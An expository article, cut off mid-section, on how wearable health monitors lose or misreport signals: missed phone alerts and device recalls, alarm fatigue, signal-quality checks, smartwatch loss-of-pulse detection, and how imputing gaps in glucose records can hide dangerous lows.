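In February 2025, the FDA warned users of glucose monitors, insulin pumps and automated dosing systems about missed phone alerts, which it traced to settings, accessories and system updates. According to the agency's press release, some users believed they had set up the alerts correctly, and missed alerts "may have contributed" to serious harm in some cases, including severe low and high blood sugar, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid when the body lacks insulin) and death. The agency did not publish a count, so the warning doesn't show how common the problem is.

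The FDA advises users to turn off automatic operating system updates and to check that the medical app supports a new version before installing it. After an update, or after connecting a new accessory, they should confirm their alert settings and watch the app to make sure alerts come through. They should check volume, vibration and notifications at least once a month, call technical support if alerts fail, and report problems to the agency.

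This advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to the patient. A phone that stops sounding alerts the day after a monthly check can stay silent for weeks, and postponing system updates also delays security fixes. The agency has also asked companies to do more, and is working with them on continuous testing of the phone settings that affect alerts.

A dedicated receiver doesn't depend on the phone's settings, but its own speaker can fail. Dexcom recalled receivers in 2025 because a faulty speaker might not sound when glucose was dangerously high or low. MedTech Dive (2025) reported that more than 700,000 had been distributed worldwide, and FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* lists at least 56 reported injuries and no deaths. Users should test the speaker each time they charge the receiver, though the notice warns that a speaker that passes may still fail later.

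In a heart monitoring service run by Philips, alerts were lost much later in the process. Patients wore an ECG device at home, software identified abnormal rhythms, and technicians were supposed to review them and tell the doctor. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* reports that the software failed to route some events to the technicians between July 2022 and July 2024. The missed events included ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. The FDA knew of 109 injuries and two deaths reported as related to the failure. The sensor had recorded these events and the algorithm had flagged them, so testing either one would not have revealed the problem.

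Alert delivery is another factor in the calculation. If one alert in ten fails to arrive, the 65% of events caught at 72% availability becomes 58%. Someone must then respond. In one hospital trial that Dong and Yang reviewed, nurses documented no acknowledgement of or response to an alert in 28% of cases in the monitored group. Some nurses may have responded without writing it down, but the trial can't show how many.

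### When no alert seems to mean no problem

Patients in the studies that Dong and Yang reviewed generally found monitoring reassuring, particularly overnight. *Nurses’ experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards*, a 2025 review of nine studies, found that nurses felt more secure too, but listed less contact with patients among the disadvantages. This reassurance becomes a hazard when people trust the device to detect more than it can. One user quoted in *Patient experiences of continuous glucose monitoring and sensor‐augmented insulin pump therapy* described "a false sense of security" that patients notice only after the device has let them down.

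On a ward, a quiet monitor can harm patients by leading staff to check them less often. Suppose routine checks alone catch 40% of events and the wearable catches 65%, and the two miss events independently. Together they catch 1 − (0.60 × 0.35) = 79%. If staff stop checking, the figure falls to 65%. If the wearable's signal is also available only 50% of the time during events, the wearable alone catches 45%, slightly more than the 40% that routine checks catch alone.

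Routine checks miss a lot, which is a good reason to use a wearable. In one study in the Dong and Yang review, continuous monitoring found oxygen below 92% in 98% of patients after abdominal surgery, while routine checks found it in 16%. But most of the comparative studies kept routine checks alongside the device, so their results don't show what happens when a ward reduces those checks. The reviewers recommend keeping some routine checks until a hospital has shown that its system is reliable.

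### When a wrong value is worse than a gap

In November 2025, Abbott began recalling about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the US because of falsely low readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines and estimated that about half the sensors had already been used or had expired. By then, the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide (57 in the US) and seven deaths (none in the US), which it called "potentially associated" with the fault. The FDA's notice gives a later count of 860 serious injuries and the same number of deaths.

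To show that the fault caused any of these injuries, an investigator would have to establish that the sensor read low, that the person acted on the reading, and that the action led to the injury. People with diabetes can have dangerously high or low glucose even while wearing a working sensor. Dividing 860 by 3 million doesn't give an injury rate, because the injuries are worldwide and the sensors are only those in the US.

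It is clear how a false low reading can harm someone, but not how many people have been harmed. Someone whose glucose is already high acts on the reading, and their glucose climbs further. A blank screen would probably have been safer for anyone with a blood glucose meter to hand, because it would have prompted them to use it. The false number gave them no such prompt, especially since the Libre 3 is meant to replace blood tests for most treatment decisions. Abbott tells users to check with a meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. Vandhna Sharma, an endocrinologist interviewed by WTOP, advises a finger-prick test after every low reading, which would catch a false low but not a falsely normal reading.

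A wrong value is therefore worse than a visible gap when someone will act on it directly, the action could hurt them and nothing else is likely to contradict it. When the error is small, the gap can be worse. A sensor that reads 10 mg/dL too low will still wake a sleeping wearer for a real low, only slightly early, but a blank screen won't wake them unless the device also sounds an alarm. False signals are more dangerous in automated devices, which can act without a person believing the signal first. For example, the Tandem Mobi pumps described in Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) suspended insulin after detecting blockages that did not exist, and had 1,248 associated serious injuries by October 2026.

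### The cost of announcing every gap

Sounding a warning for every signal gap, so that none passes silently, can cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms or switch them off after too many false or unnecessary ones. The problem is well known in intensive care. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false alarm rates of 86% to 99.5% and a load of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Nurses have ignored alarms or turned them off, and the FDA has attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

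Equipment warnings can make up most of the alerts staff receive. In one ward study that Dong and Yang reviewed, 878 of 972 alerts (90.3%) were technical. Reviewers judged that only 33 of the other 94 reflected a real problem with the patient, so staff received about 29 alerts for each of those 33.

Families tire of alarms as well. Giza and colleagues cite an anonymous survey in which about a quarter of parents and carers of children with type 1 diabetes admitted not responding to repeated glucose alarms. In another study they cite, half of the people who had stopped using their glucose monitor blamed too many alarms. A warning meant to restore a briefly lost signal can therefore lead someone to stop using the monitor altogether.

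One answer is to let software deal with technical alerts. In *Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Feasibility of a Novel Clinical Decision*, Alcoceba-Herrero, Coco-Martín and colleagues (2024) monitored 103 people isolating at home with Covid-19. Their wearables generated 60,618 alerts, and the system resolved about 95% of them without telling staff, partly by asking patients whether they were exercising. The load on staff was manageable, but none of the patients went on to need hospital care, so the trial couldn't test whether the system would have dismissed a real emergency.

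The number of alarms depends heavily on the alarm settings. Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, applied different settings to data from the same 76 home patients and got between 65 and 3,113 alarms. More frequent readings led to earlier detection but also more alarms.

### Choosing which gaps to announce

Sigvardt and colleagues tested a rule that combines severity with duration on 98 patients recently discharged from hospital. The worse the reading, the sooner the alert. For blood oxygen the rule was:

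| Oxygen saturation | Time before an alert |
|---|---|
| 92% or below | 60 minutes |
| 88% or below | 10 minutes |
| 85% or below | 5 minutes |
| 80% or below | 1 minute |

Without filtering, the median patient generated 74 alerts a day across all vital signs. Removing artefacts reduced this only to 67, but adding the severity and duration rule cut it to 5. Three patients had a serious adverse event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before the event, their unfiltered alert counts were 17, 22 and 34. The rule cut these to 0, 3 and 8, so one patient would have had no warning. The unfiltered counts were not much use either, since all three were below the daily median of 74. Three cases are too few to show whether the rule is safe, and the researchers do not claim that it is.

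The same logic can decide which gaps deserve a warning. During a gap the device can't measure severity, so the designer has to ask how much harm an unseen event could do and how quickly. In the worst case the event begins at the moment the signal disappears, which gives a deadline:

Latest useful warning = time from onset to serious harm − time needed to respond

If an undetected fall in oxygen could seriously harm a ward patient within 30 minutes, and a nurse needs 10 minutes to arrive and act, the device must sound a warning within 20 minutes of losing the signal. These figures are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set them for each use. The deadline should be earlier if the last readings were already low or falling. A gap in the data for a sleep score needs no alarm, however long it lasts, and a note in the morning is enough.

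A short delay before alerting can prevent most alerts about missing data. In the Garmin recording from one person with epilepsy, a device that waited just over three minutes would not have alerted for about nine in ten gaps in the oxygen readings. It would also need a limit on total missing time, say over the past hour, because a long run of two-minute gaps can hide as much as a single long one.

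Gaps can also block alerts that require a reading to stay abnormal for a set time. If an alert requires 60 minutes of low oxygen and the timer restarts after every missing value, one missing minute every 45 minutes will prevent the alert all night. Pausing the timer during short gaps avoids this, as long as longer gaps trigger their own warning.

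## Telling a failed sensor from a sick patient

A device has to recognise a gap before it can warn anyone about it. That is easy when no data arrive and harder when the sensor keeps sending meaningless numbers. Illness can also produce the same signal as a fault. An irregular heartbeat resembles movement noise, and a stopped heart produces a signal like that of a watch left on a bedside table. Software that discards every strange signal will therefore miss some of the patients it should detect.

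### Contact, flat lines and impossible values

The system should first check whether the device is on the body. Pixel watches do this with infrared light, according to *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), Google's instructions for an emergency feature on the watches. Skin temperature is a second check, but the reading takes minutes to fall after the watch comes off, so it is more useful for labelling a gap in the data afterwards than for an urgent decision.

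Software can then test the raw signal for values that a working sensor on a living person should not produce. *A real-world dataset of group emotion experiences based on physiological data* flags PPG that stays near zero or at the top of the sensor's scale for more than four seconds. It also flags heart rates below 40 or above 200 beats per minute, and recordings missing more than 7% of their data. These tests need little computing power, but they catch only gross failures.

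### One signal quality index, step by step

A disturbed signal can pass all these tests, so many devices also examine the shape of each beat. Wang, Mohseni and colleagues (2023), in *PulseDB*, describe an index that scores ten seconds of ECG or PPG at a time:

1. Find the peak of every beat.
2. Apply three rules. The heart rate must be between 40 and 180 beats per minute, no two neighbouring peaks may be more than 3 seconds apart, and the longest interval between peaks must be less than 2.2 times the shortest. A segment that breaks any rule fails.
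3. Take the median interval, W, and cut out a window of length W around each peak.
4. Average the windows to make a template of this person's beat.
5. Calculate the correlation r between each beat and the template, where 1 means an identical shape, and average the results:

SQI = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

An ECG segment passes if the index is above 0.66 and a PPG segment if it is above 0.86.

If someone's heart beats steadily every 0.8 seconds and the software misses one beat, the longest interval becomes 1.6 seconds, twice the shortest, and the segment can still pass. If it misses two in a row, the ratio is 3 and the segment fails, as it should. But atrial fibrillation, a common disorder, makes the pulse irregular. If a patient's intervals range from 0.45 to 1.05 seconds, the ratio is 2.3, so the segment fails even if the recording is perfect.

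Wang and colleagues ran the index on 5.2 million segments from hospital patients, after cleaning the data by other means. The three rules rejected 4.1% of the PPG segments, and the shape test rejected only 0.3% of the rest. All these segments had already closely matched the pressure wave from a sensor inside the patient's artery, so many of the rejected ones were probably good recordings of abnormal hearts, though miscounted beats could explain some of the rejections.

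The cut-offs also depend on the hardware. According to *Self-Supervised and Topological Signal-Quality Assessment for Any PPG Device* (2025), manufacturers tune them by hand for each combination of light colour and mechanical design. A team that borrows a cut-off from another watch should retest it on its own device.

### Cross-checks between sensors

A second sensor can help explain a strange signal. The algorithm in *Continuous 24-h Photoplethysmogram Monitoring Enables Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* accepts a minute of PPG only if the accelerometer shows little hand movement and the PPG itself is steady. In a check on 50 patients, 92.7% of the accepted minutes were high quality. *Determining respiratory rate from photoplethysmogram and electrocardiogram signals* requires, among other conditions, that the heart rates from ECG and PPG differ by less than 10 beats per minute.

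Agreement between two sensors is good evidence that both are working, but disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and sometimes neither is. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 43 deaths recorded in intensive care. In 21 of them, the heart still had electrical activity when the pulse disappeared. An ECG can show a heart rate at that moment while the PPG correctly shows no pulse. If software discards the PPG because it disagrees with the ECG, it loses the evidence of cardiac arrest.

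Most of the common checks have a medical condition that can trip them:

| Check | Fault it looks for | Condition that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Skin temperature | Device off the body | Poor circulation |
| Flat line | Disconnected sensor | Cardiac arrest |
| Heart rate range | Miscounted beats | Very slow or very fast rhythm |
| Regular intervals | Movement noise | Atrial fibrillation |
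| Little movement | Disturbed signal | Seizure |

### Where to set the threshold

Strictly rejecting poor signals makes the remaining data more accurate but leaves gaps. In *Wrist-worn device combining PPG and ECG can be reliably used*, an algorithm checked 16,980 five-minute stretches of PPG for atrial fibrillation and rejected 46% of them as too poor to judge. On the rest, it achieved 95.6% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity. It rejected 69% of stretches by day and 21% by night. If atrial fibrillation was as common in the rejected stretches as in the others, the algorithm detected only about 30% of it by day. That hardly matters for someone whose irregular rhythm lasts all week, because one clean night is enough to find it, but short daytime episodes could easily go undetected.

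The gaps may also be more common in people with irregular heart rhythms. In *Influence of Photoplethysmogram Signal Quality on Pulse Arrival Time during Polysomnography*, a study of sleep recordings from 2,055 people, a smaller share of the PPG signal counted as high quality during irregular rhythms than during regular ones. The signal may really have been worse, or the quality index may have classified irregularity as noise.

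*Assessing the impact of signal quality on heart rate detection* (Zhao, Lahdenoja and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations because people labelled the quality of the recordings by eye. The study recorded 49 hospital patients with heart conditions for about a day each and split them into training and test groups. The share of good signal was higher in atrial fibrillation than in normal rhythm in the training group (63% against 54%), but lower in the test group (50% against 60%). Atrial fibrillation therefore didn't consistently make the signal worse, at least in this small sample. But the automatic classifiers judged quality less accurately in atrial fibrillation, with an average area under the curve of 0.93 against 0.95.

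The team also tried a filter that removed beats when the intervals between them varied too much. It halved the heart rate error in atrial fibrillation, but together with the quality classifier it also removed many of the atrial fibrillation samples, because varying intervals are the main sign of the condition.

Rejecting too little bad data is also risky, because it can make a detector miss an illness or report one that isn't there. In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on simulated 25-second PPG signals with added disturbances. One was a neural network that worked on the raw signal, and the other used measures of rhythm irregularity. Twelve seconds of disturbance from a shifting sensor cut the network's sensitivity from 0.92 to 0.40 and the rhythm-based detector's from 0.94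 to 0.63. Poor skin contact mainly caused false alarms in the rhythm-based detector, whose specificity fell from 0.94 to 0.73.

Smartwatch users do receive false alarms of this kind. In *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, 15 of 85 people received an alert for atrial fibrillation, and an ECG patch found no sign of it in 10 of them. Noisy PPG during normal rhythm caused 19 of their 35 false alerts.

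A device needs a quality check that does not depend on the model's own confidence, because the model can be wrong without its result being marked as uncertain. Sološenko and colleagues tested conformal prediction, a method that marks a result as uncertain when the model's output doesn't clearly favour one answer. Discarding uncertain results removed 36% to 64% of the rhythm-based detector's false positives, but only 6% to 12% of the network's. With a shifting sensor, the network missed 60% of atrial fibrillation, yet only 6% of its results were marked as uncertain.

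To choose a threshold, a team can plot the share of data kept against the error in the remaining data, with separate curves for regular and irregular rhythms. A single curve will mostly reflect people with regular rhythms, because there are more of them.

### Giving a poor signal less weight

Software can combine two sensors and rely more on the better one, rather than accepting or rejecting a signal outright. Krishnan and Janakiraman (2026) studied this for ECG and PPG in *CardioFusion-AI*, using real recordings for one part of the work and simulated signals for the other.

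The real recordings tested only the first stage, which finds beats and scores signal quality, and not the methods for combining the sensors. In 53 intensive-care patients, the average heart rate error was 1.61 beats per minute from ECG and 2.78 from PPG.

To compare methods, the researchers simulated pairs of eight-second signals with known heart rates and damaged one or both. They trained each of eight models five times. The table gives the average error of four approaches, in beats per minute, when one sensor was missing completely.

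| Method | PPG missing | ECG missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the surviving sensor alone | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| Fixed equal weights | 5.77 | 7.01 |
| Attention, which lets each signal affect how the model uses the other | 2.97 | 3.17 |
| Adjustable weights, with the quality index as an input | 1.56 | 4.36 |

When one sensor dropped out, the model with adjustable weights moved more than 98% of the weight to the surviving sensor. But when both sensors were present and damaged to different degrees, its weights barely followed signal quality (a correlation of 0.10). Attention had the lowest error overall, 1.66 beats per minute, though none of the planned comparisons between attention and the adjustable methods was statistically significant. The ranking still needs to be tested on real signals.

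This simulation represented a missing sensor as noise with no heartbeat in it, which is roughly what a PPG sensor records when the heart stops. A model trained this way could learn to ignore the PPG and report a normal rate from the ECG during a cardiac arrest. A product that combines the two signals should therefore check for a lost pulse before combining them.

### No pulse, or no wrist?

Google's loss-of-pulse feature has to tell a stopped heart from a removed watch within about a minute, and a mistake either leaves someone without help or sends an ambulance to an empty room. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, and Google's instructions describe the sequence:

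1. The green light that measures heart rate shows a sudden large drop in the pulse signal while the accelerometer shows the wearer is still.
2. A neural network uses the pulse and movement data to estimate the probability that the pulse has stopped.
3. The watch turns on extra lights, including infrared and red, and changes their strength to look for a weak pulse.
4. It vibrates and asks whether the wearer is OK. A tap, a movement or a detected pulse cancels the alert.
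5. After 15 seconds without a response, it sounds a loud alarm and starts a 20-second countdown, which the wearer can cancel only by tapping.
6. It tries to call the emergency services, and plays a message with the wearer's approximate location.

The background checks can take up to 20 seconds before the first prompt. The prompts remove most of the remaining errors. In one study, wearers cleared 15 of the 16 prompts that appeared. Prompts offer less protection when nobody is wearing the watch, because the owner may be too far away to hear them. Google says false alerts can occur when a removed watch still registers as being on the wrist, or when someone sleeps on an arm in a way that cuts off its blood flow.

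Cardiac arrest is so rare that researchers would have to follow people for millions of person-years to record a few hundred cases. Instead, the team first recorded patients whose doctors briefly stopped their hearts to test an implanted defibrillator. The signal at the wrist looked similar when a tourniquet cut off blood flow to a healthy person's arm, so the team used tourniquets to collect the remaining examples. The development data included 99 people with simulated pulse loss and more than 100,000 hours of ordinary life. In some of the later tests, stunt actors wore tourniquets and acted out collapses (Rudrapatna and Gadh, 2024, *Loss of Pulse Detection*).

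*Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 67.23% in the tourniquet tests (95% confidence interval 64.32% to 70.05%) and one unintended emergency call per 21.67 user-years of everyday wear. Google's instructions give less favourable figures from a narrower set of studies, with a sensitivity of 64.5% after adjusting for simulated collapses and one false call per 7.75 user-years.

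### How many of the calls would be real

One unintended call in 22 years sounds negligible, but cardiac arrest is far rarer than that. Edgar and colleagues cite a rate of 50 to 100 cardiac arrests outside hospital per 100,000 person-years, or 0.5 to 1 per 1,000. For every 1,000 user-years:

True calls = arrests × sensitivity = 1 × 0.6723 = 0.67

Unintended calls = 1,000 / 21.67 = 46

| Test results used | Arrests per 1,000 user-years | True calls | Unintended calls | Share of calls that are real |
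|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 1 | 0.67 | 46 | 1 in 70 |
| Shah and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.34 | 46 | 1 in 140 |
| Google's instructions | 1 | 0.65 | 129 | 1 in 200 |
| Google's instructions | 0.5 | 0.32 | 129 | 1 in 400 |

The unintended-call rate is very uncertain because the researchers saw only one such call in 21.67 user-years. A standard 95% interval for a single event runs from about 1 to 257 calls per 1,000 user-years. The number of true calls may also be too high. Google excludes people with known coronary disease and some other heart conditions, so the intended users probably have fewer arrests than the general population.

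A feature can still be worthwhile when most of its calls are false. About half of these arrests happen with nobody there to call for help. Shah and Sunshine cite survival rates in the Seattle area of 20% for witnessed arrests and 4% for unwitnessed ones. If a call from the watch gave the full benefit of a witness, a million user-years at the higher arrest rate would yield about 54 extra survivors and 46,000 unintended calls, or roughly 860 calls per survivor. At the lower arrest rate, it would be about 1,700 calls per survivor. Both figures are optimistic because a watch can't start chest compressions as a bystander can. But call handlers in many countries assess each call, so they wouldn't send an ambulance for every unintended one. The emergency services bear much of this burden, so they should have a say in whether it is acceptable.

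### What a tourniquet cannot imitate

The 67% sensitivity is for a blocked arm artery and could be quite different for cardiac arrest. A tourniquet stops the pulse in the arm abruptly in someone whose heart and brain are working. Edgar and colleagues note that 60% to 80% of arrests outside hospital involve rhythms that a defibrillator can't shock, and that blood pressure may fall gradually beforehand, whereas Google's first step looks for a sudden drop. Some people also gasp or twitch after their heart stops, and movement can cancel the first prompt.

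Edgar and colleagues tested a different wristband on real arrests, in patients from whom doctors were withdrawing life support. Their algorithm compares the height of the pulse signal with its level over the previous two hours. If the height has fallen by 67%, the algorithm calculates a signal quality index, and it raises an alarm when the signal stays both weak and low in quality for 20 seconds. Most devices would discard such a signal.

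The algorithm detected all 23 arrests in the test group (95% confidence interval 82% to 100%) and raised one false alarm in 172.5 hours, which would be about 51 per year of continuous wear. These patients were sedated and lying still, and unlike a wearer at home, they couldn't cancel an alarm. In all three false alarms across the study, including its training groups, the red and infrared signals still showed a pulse after the algorithm had stopped detecting one in the green signal. This supports Google's decision to check other colours before calling for help.

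There is still very little evidence from daily life. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* describes one person whose wristband recorded an arrest. Researchers detected it afterwards by running the algorithm on the data. The wearer fell about 8 to 10 seconds after the pulse disappeared, so a detector that requires stillness has to allow for a fall first. The European Resuscitation Council's 2025 guidelines recommend using wearable arrest detection only within formal research programmes.

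### A public dataset of lost pulses and unworn watches

Google's training data are private, but *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* (Demirel, Akay and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public dataset. The researchers inflated a cuff on the arms of 20 healthy adults while an ultrasound scanner confirmed that blood had stopped flowing. Of the 20.35 hours of smartwatch data, 1.40 contain pulse loss and 3.98 come from a watch that nobody was wearing. The best model had a sensitivity of 92.8% and made one false detection per hour. The abstract gives 97.1% as the accuracy, but the results table lists that figure as specificity.

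One false detection per hour is 24 a day, or about 190,000 times the rate of unintended calls in the Google studies. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Google's figure includes only calls that got past every check and prompt. But even if wearers dismissed 15 of every 16 false detections, each watch would still make three emergency calls every two days, and most people would switch the feature off before it could help them.

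A specificity of 97.1% is far too low for a test that runs all day. The model classifies an eight-second window every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, so a false-positive rate of 2.9% would produce about 52 false detections an hour. The reported rate of one per hour presumably comes from counting each run of neighbouring errors as a single detection.

The model may also have relied on cues specific to the experiment. Using only the accelerometer, it still detected pulse loss with 89.1% sensitivity, although the researchers could see no clear heartbeat in the movement data. It may have learned to recognise how people held their arms under the cuff, which would not help it detect a real cardiac arrest.

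The dataset best shows why a model needs examples of unworn watches. When the researchers left those recordings out of the training data, sensitivity fell to 76.3% and false detections rose to 4.4 per hour. On a separate dataset of daily activities, the full model made only 0.3 to 0.5 false detections per hour, but the participants were wearing the device. A realistic test would also include watches on bedside tables, on chargers and in bags.

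## Deciding whether to fill a gap, and what the error costs

Once a device detects a gap, its software can leave the gap empty or fill it with estimates. Filling keeps charts continuous and lets models that need complete inputs keep running. But an estimate on a chart looks just like a measurement, and estimates tend to be least accurate when the patient is acutely unwell.

Suppose a glucose sensor reads 90 mg/dL at 02:00 and 85 at 03:00, and records nothing in between. At 02:30 the wearer's glucose drops to 52, well below the usual alert threshold of 70.

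| Source of the 02:30 value | Glucose (mg/dL) | Error | Below 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 52 | – | Yes |
| Last value carried forward | 90 | 38 | No |
| Straight line between the readings | 87.5 | 35.5 | No |

The straight line gives 90 + (30/60) × (85 − 90) = 87.5. Both methods remove the hypoglycaemia from the record, so the night looks uneventful. A more sophisticated method can't reliably recover the low from these two readings either, because glucose can start and end the hour at the same values with or without a dip.

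### The methods, live and in hindsight

Software that leaves a gap empty has to record that the value is missing. *GlucoFM* (2026), a model trained on CGM records, places readings on a five-minute grid and marks each empty slot as unobserved. It keeps gaps of up to an hour in the record this way and splits the record in two at longer gaps.

Carrying the last value forward assumes that nothing has changed since the last reading. Interpolation draws a line between the readings on either side of the gap or, in some versions, a curve that follows the nearby trend.

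Learned imputation fills gaps using patterns from other recordings. BRITS, a recurrent neural network, processes a record step by step, once forwards and once backwards, keeping a running summary as it goes. It estimates each missing value from this summary and any other signals still present. Training penalises disagreement between the forward and backward estimates.

SAITS is a transformer, a network that can relate any point in a window to any other. It makes a first estimate of the missing values, fills the gaps with it, estimates the values again and combines the two estimates. Diffusion models such as CSDI start with random noise in the gap and remove it in many small steps, guided by the observed readings. Repeated runs give different fills, but each run takes a lot of computing.

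Multiple imputation deliberately keeps several plausible versions of the missing data. Five versions of the 02:30 reading might be 88, 84, 79, 66 and 58. Their average is 75, so averaging them first would erase the low again. The analyst should instead repeat the whole analysis on each version, which here shows a low in two of the five, and then combine the results. With m versions, the variance of a combined estimate is

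T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average variance within the versions and B is the variance between them. B carries the uncertainty that a single fill would hide.

Several of these methods change or stop working in live use. At 02:30 the 03:00 reading does not exist, so the software can't draw a line to it. BRITS loses its backward pass, and SAITS and diffusion models have only the data before the gap. Filling a gap live is therefore forecasting, which is harder. Most published tests hide a stretch in the middle of a finished recording, so their error figures are probably too low for a live device.

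### Why a low average error can hide every low

If 98 of 100 gaps fall in steady periods and the other two each contain a low like the one at 02:30, interpolation is wrong by 3 mg/dL in each steady gap and by 35.5 mg/dL in each of the other two. Its average error is (98 × 3 + 2 × 35.5) / 100 = 3.65 mg/dL, and it misses both lows. A method that is wrong by 6 mg/dL everywhere has a larger average error, but it would estimate the lows at 58 mg/dL at most and catch both.

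In *The Stationarity Bias*, Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) tested steady and changing periods separately. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight. In steady half-hours from young children with type 1 diabetes, the error was 2.75 mg/dL for interpolation and 6.10 for SAITS. They then simulated episodes of low glucose and hid the hour around each one. True glucose in those hours averaged 83.2 mg/dL. The average estimate was 108.7 from interpolation and 97.3 from SAITS, so SAITS was more accurate but still about 14 mg/dL too high.

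Learned models do not always improve on interpolation. Of the eight that the team tested around the lows, only SAITS and one other had a smaller root-mean-square error.

Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues suggest using interpolation for gaps in steady periods and a learned model for the rest. But the software has to determine which kind of gap it is without the missing readings. Glucose readings of 90 and 85 an hour apart look steady, so a system that relied on them would use interpolation and miss a low between them.

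The length of the gap matters too. In *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid single stretches of glucose data from 352 people and compared existing methods with their own model, CAIR. The table gives root-mean-square errors in mg/dL.

| Gap | Straight line | Curve (Akima) | CAIR | SAITS | BRITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.20 | 2.76 | 2.84 | 4.60 | 6.25 |
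| 30 minutes | 5.64 | 5.01 | 5.03 | 7.54 | 9.42 |
| 60 minutes | 9.09 | 8.61 | 8.23 | 11.79 | 13.33 |

Here SAITS did worse than a straight line, although it had done better around the simulated lows. Both results could hold if most of these gaps fell in steady periods. Huang and colleagues don't think it's realistic to fill gaps longer than about an hour, because the readings on either side don't contain enough information about what happened between them.

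The same team varied which values went missing. Interpolation's error was 2.9 mg/dL when isolated readings disappeared at random, 12.3 when blocks disappeared during activity, and 28.9 when blocks disappeared because glucose was below 70 or above 150. CAIR's errors were 2.7, 10.3 and 23.5. Part of the increase comes from hiding blocks instead of single readings, so the reason for the gaps does not explain all of it. But a team that tests only on randomly deleted readings could underestimate its error tenfold.

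### How the error reaches a decision

Training pulls estimates towards typical values. Suppose that on 100 nights with readings like those at 02:00 and 03:00, glucose at 02:30 was 88 on 90 nights and 52 on the other ten. If training minimises squared error, the best single estimate is the average, 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 52 = 84.4. For absolute error, it is the median, 88. In both cases, never predicting a low gives the smallest error, even though one in ten of these nights has one.

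Filled data also vary too little. In simulated after-meal periods, Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 62 mg/dL in the true readings and 26 mg/dL in the values SAITS filled in. A doctor using the filled record would greatly underestimate how much a patient's glucose swings after meals.

Treating estimates as readings makes later results look more certain than they are. If a sleep study records 70 nights and fills in 30 more with the average of those 70, the usual formula gives a standard error about 30% smaller, even though the filled values add no new information. An alert algorithm has a similar problem when it receives an estimate of 87.5 that isn't labeled as one.

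A good score on a prediction made from filled data doesn't show that the filled values are right. Huang and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from blood pressure alone. When they deleted 30% of the readings at random and filled the gaps by interpolation, the predictions were slightly better than those from the complete record, with an area under the curve of 0.692 against 0.679. They think interpolation helped by smoothing out noise. A model that detects sudden drops in pressure would need some of the detail that smoothing removes.

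If the gaps are related to the missing values, filling them can also preserve a bias. The paper on GLU, a software package for analysing glucose records, gives the example of a swimmer whose sensor comes off in the water. If swimming lowers the wearer's glucose, the recorded average is too high, and filling the gaps with that average leaves it too high.

Cichosz, Hartvig and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in Glucose Metrics are Directly Related to Low Coverage*, looked for such a pattern in more than 35 million days of CGM data from 97,988 people. In the largest group, users of connected insulin pens, median time in the target range was 42.6% on days with less than 70% of readings and 57.2% on other days. Much of that difference may come from differences between people. Within the same person, a day with 70% of readings had about 2 to 4 percentage points less time in range than a complete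 day, depending on the dataset.

The researchers suspect that people sometimes neglect both the sensor and their treatment. Daily figures can't show what glucose did during the missing hours, so the evidence that data are missing not at random is only suggestive, but it is enough to make filling gaps with a person's usual values risky. Filling would also hide the low coverage, which may itself be a sign to a doctor that the patient is struggling.

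### When a filled value cannot change an alert

Filling is harmless for a threshold alert when the whole uncertainty interval lies on one side of the threshold. Let L and U be the lower and upper limits for the lowest glucose at any time in the gap. With an alert below 70 mg/dL:

- If L is 70 or more, the device should stay quiet wherever in the interval the true value lies.
- If U is below 70, it should sound the alert.
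- If L is below 70 and U is 70 or more, the estimate can't settle the question, and the device should treat the period as a gap.

The interval's reliability depends on the errors used to build it. A rough 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus twice the root-mean-square error. For the 02:30 estimate of 87.5, interpolation's error of 9.09 for hour-long gaps gives an interval of 69 to 106, which barely crosses the threshold and excludes the true value of 52. The error of 28.94 from gaps at extreme glucose gives 30 to 145, which includes the true value but is too wide to rule out a low. A team that tests only on ordinary gaps can therefore get narrow intervals that miss the true value during emergencies.

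For live use, a limit on how fast the body can change may be easier to defend than a learned interval. If glucose can fall by at most r mg/dL per minute, it cannot drop below 70 mg/dL for (last reading − 70) / r minutes after the signal stops. If r is 4, for illustration, a reading of 180 gives 27 minutes and a reading of 90 gives five. In the example, the device could rule out a low only until 02:05. Clinicians would have to choose r, and the designer should subtract a margin for sensor error from the last reading.

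### BRITS and SAITS on one Garmin wearer

Glucose changes more slowly than heart rate, so results from one may not apply to the other. In August 2026, Goodman and colleagues tested BRITS and SAITS on nine Garmin signals from the person with epilepsy whose gaps they had measured. They copied real gaps from the training data, including which signals had disappeared together, and hid the same patterns in six-hour stretches of test data. Researchers usually hide scattered values at random instead.

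For each signal, they sorted the gaps by length. "Typical" gaps were no longer than the median, and "severe" gaps were in the longest quarter. A severe heart rate gap lasted more than about an hour, but a severe oxygen gap could be as short as two minutes. The table gives the average error in standard deviations of each signal.

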